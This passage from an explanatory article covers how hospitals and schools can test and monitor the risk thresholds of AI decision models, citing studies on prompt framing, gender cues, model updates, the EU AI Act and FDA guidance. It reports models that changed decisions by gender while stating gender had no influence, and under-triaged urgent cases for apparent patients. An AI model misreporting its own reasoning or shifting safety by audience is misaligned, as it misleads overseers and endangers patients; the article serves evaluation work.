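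As with the two tuberculosis tests, the better choice also depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had an emergency and the models' rates stayed the same, model A would catch 19 and raise about 218 false alarms, while model B would catch 16 and raise about 54. The two would then tie if a missed emergency counted as about 54 times as bad as a false alarm, and B would be better if it counted as 20 times as bad. Vendors often test on a set with a much higher share of emergencies than a hospital sees, so the hospital should ask for the results recalculated for its own patients.

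With so few emergencies, a difference of three in the number caught could easily be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should still take the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a person rushing home should take the bus that has been faster on average. They accept that the uncertainty matters when deciding whether to do more research. A hospital that can wait may prefer to review more cases first.

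### Four checks

A good score on one set of cases doesn't show that a model will keep to its setting. A buyer can ask for four further results and should repeat at least some of the tests on its own cases.

| Question | Test | What to ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reach the requested setting? | Request at least two ratios, such as 1:1 and 10:1, and infer the ratio from its decisions | The measured ratio beside each requested one |
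| Does it keep the setting when irrelevant details change? | Reword the same cases, or change who is asking | How many decisions changed, and in which direction |
| Is the setting the same across groups? | Change only the person's gender or background, and compare reviewed cases by group | Misses and false alarms for each group |
| Does it survive an update? | Run the same cases on the old and new versions | The ratio, misses and false alarms for both |

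The second and third checks need a baseline, because a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same. If 4% of decisions change when someone repeats the question and 10% change when it comes from a patient instead of a doctor, who asks probably matters. If both figures are 10%, the model is just inconsistent.

### Who seems to be asking

*Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026) tested how ChatGPT's triage varied with the apparent user. In January 2026, the researchers gave the model, labelled "GPT-5.2 Instant", 80 invented cases of shoulder and elbow problems, 24 of which needed urgent assessment, for example because of a suspected joint infection. They entered each case three times, with a prompt that had the model answer a patient, support a general physician or support an orthopaedic surgeon. The model under-triaged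 10 of the 24 urgent cases (41.7%) with the patient prompt, six (25%) with the physician prompt and three (12.5%) with the surgeon prompt.

If anything, the model should have been more cautious with patients. The medical facts were identical, but a patient at home has no clinician to notice a mistake, so a miss is likely to do more harm.

The numbers are small, however. The odds of under-triage were five times as high with the patient prompt as with the surgeon prompt, but the uncertainty range is 1.2 to 21.5, and the difference between the patient and physician prompts could easily be due to chance. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between answers. The prompts also differed in more than the audience. The physician prompt asked which delays to avoid, and the surgeon prompt asked whether "urgent escalation" was indicated. Either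 phrase could have made the answers more urgent.

The study also can't show whether the model's threshold moved, because it doesn't break down over-triage, which occurred in three of the 56 non-urgent cases, by prompt. If the surgeon prompt also produced more over-triage, it probably lowered the threshold. If it didn't, the model may have recognised urgent cases better when the prompt used professional terms. Gökmen and colleagues caution against concluding that the model deliberately adjusts its risk tolerance to the user. A hospital that repeats the test should count over-triage and under-triage for every prompt and keep the answer format fixed, since a change of format alone can change triage results.

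A model that always gave the same advice would pass any test that changes only irrelevant details, so the test also needs cases in which a relevant detail changes. Gökmen and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in one clinical fact, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In six pairs the model's advice didn't change as it should have, usually because it didn't become more urgent when the researchers added a warning sign.

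### Justified differences and stereotypes

A model's risk attitude can also change with the gender a prompt assigns it. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models a standard series of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rose from 10% to 100% over the series. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches, so more than four safe choices indicate risk aversion.

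Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner were more risk-averse when the prompt told them they were a woman than when it told them they were a man. Grok-3 may have done the reverse, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed close to risk-neutral either way. The researchers also told models they were a finance minister or a person living through a disaster, among other roles and situations. Grok-3-mini's choices ranged from cautious to risk-seeking depending on the prompt. DeepSeek-chat took more risks when told to be highly cautious, which is a good reason to test whether a model follows such an instruction.

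All of these models now have successors, and small lotteries are a poor guide to medical decisions. The study is more useful for deciding whether a gender difference is a fault. Mazyaki and colleagues count the difference in the models' favour, because studies of people also find that women are more risk-averse on average. That makes sense for simulating a population, but not for advising one woman, who may be more willing to take risks than most men. Liu and colleagues found that, when asked directly, models also labelled male personas as risk-seeking and female and older ones as risk-averse.

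Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a system can represent a user's attitude to risk only if that attitude has shaped the system's. A guess based on gender doesn't meet that condition. A difference in advice is justified if it comes from something that changes the probability of harm, such as pregnancy, or the seriousness of a mistake, such as living two hours from a hospital. A preference the patient has stated can also justify a difference if the decision mainly affects that patient.

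Asking for the probability and the decision separately helps show whether a model's risk estimate or its threshold differs between groups. Suppose a model gives a man and a woman with the same chest pain a 12% chance of a heart attack but refers only the man. The threshold has changed with gender, and nothing about the patients justifies that. If it gives the man 12% and the woman 6%, the difference might be justified, and the hospital should check both figures against recorded outcomes for similar patients. However, if doctors have missed heart attacks more often in women, those records will understate women's risk.

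Asking the model whether gender influenced its decision is not a reliable check. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that all seven models tested made some different decisions when only the genders of the people in a scenario changed, and some frequently did so while reporting that gender had no influence. Swapping the roles of a man and a woman changed more decisions than replacing two men with two women, so a school testing a model on disputes between students should include such swaps.

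A single threshold doesn't produce equal error rates across groups. If emergencies are more common among older patients, it will usually send more older patients than younger ones to hospital, and raise more false alarms among them. To equalise the false alarm rates, the hospital would have to raise the threshold for older patients, which means treating a missed emergency as less serious when the patient is old. It is better to check that a similar share of patients near the cut-off in each group turn out to have emergencies.

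### Updates and monitoring

Training a new version of a model can change its caution as a side effect, as Ouyang and colleagues found with ethical training. Accuracy may not reveal the change. If a new version misses ten more emergencies and raises ten fewer false alarms, its accuracy stays the same, but if a missed emergency counts as much as ten false alarms, the hospital is worse off by the equivalent of 90 false alarms. The hospital should keep a private set of reviewed cases, many of them near the cut-off, and run each new version on it before switching.

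A hospital or school can retest the setting after a model change only if it knows the model has changed. Gökmen and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary interface, which showed a version label but gave them no control over settings such as the randomness of the answers. A contract for a clinical or school system should name the model version and require the vendor to give notice before replacing it.

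Once the system is in use, the referral rate is the easiest figure to watch. Model A refers 295 of every 1,000 patients, and if only chance were at work, that figure would usually stay between about 266 and 324. If a week's figure falls outside that range, the model may have changed, or there may only be a flu outbreak, so someone has to investigate the cause.

Missed emergencies are harder to count, because the patients are at home. Of the 705 patients whom model A doesn't refer, five have an emergency. If the hospital phoned 100 of the 705 at random, it would find no missed emergency about half the time. It would learn more by mostly calling patients just below the cut-off, plus a small random sample in case the model scored someone's risk far too low.

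One named person or committee should approve every change to the setting. The log should include the old and new ratios, the cut-off, the exact prompt, the model version, the reason for the change and the test results before and after it. A temporary change, such as a higher threshold while the department is full, should have an end time, or it may become permanent unnoticed. A regulator investigating a missed emergency could then use the log to find out which setting applied that day and who chose it.

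Reviewers should check the setting whenever there is a new model version, an edited prompt, a new group of patients or students, an unusual referral rate or a serious mistake, or when staff overrule more recommendations than before. One missed emergency is not enough reason to change the ratio, because any threshold above zero allows some misses. Reviewers should first find out whether the model misread the case or gave the patient a reasonable probability that fell below the cut-off, in which case the system worked as intended.

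### What the law requires

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Education is in Annex III, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Medical devices come under Annex I, but Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so vendors of those systems should plan for the earlier date.

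The duties will cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many state hospitals and schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Union has also given organisations that use AI a legal basis to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Without such data a hospital may be unable to compare groups, but organisations may process it only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

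Once the duties apply, a system's instructions must state its level of accuracy, "including its metrics", along with its robustness and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must also cover maintenance, including software updates, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*. Article 13 doesn't ask for the cost ratio or the threshold, so a vendor might argue that a single figure like model B's 93% is enough. A hospital could reply that the article also requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is hard when the output is a yes or no based on an unknown threshold. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) explains that the Act covers such varied systems that it is difficult to write criteria that are both general and useful.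 Technical standards may be more specific, but they are late, which is one reason for the postponement.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains which medical software the agency regulates as a device. The guidance is not binding and doesn't cover education. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device. Software for professionals is exempt only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information, supports professionals' judgement without replacing it, and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time for that review. A tool that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, even if a similar tool for longer-term risk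 is exempt.

For exempt software, the FDA recommends that vendors describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. In these recommendations, the FDA doesn't mention how the software balances missed cases against false alarms. Other rules set the requirements for software that counts as a device.

The trade-off still affects how the guidance applies. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge this. For a man with a 12% risk of prostate cancer, a biopsy is the right choice at a trade-off of 10:1 but not at 5:1, so whether it is the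 only appropriate option can depend on an unstated ratio.

Neither Article 13 nor the FDA's guidance explicitly calls for vendors to disclose the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A hospital or school that wants this information has to require it in the contract, as a ratio with the expected number of each error per 1,000 of its own patients or students.
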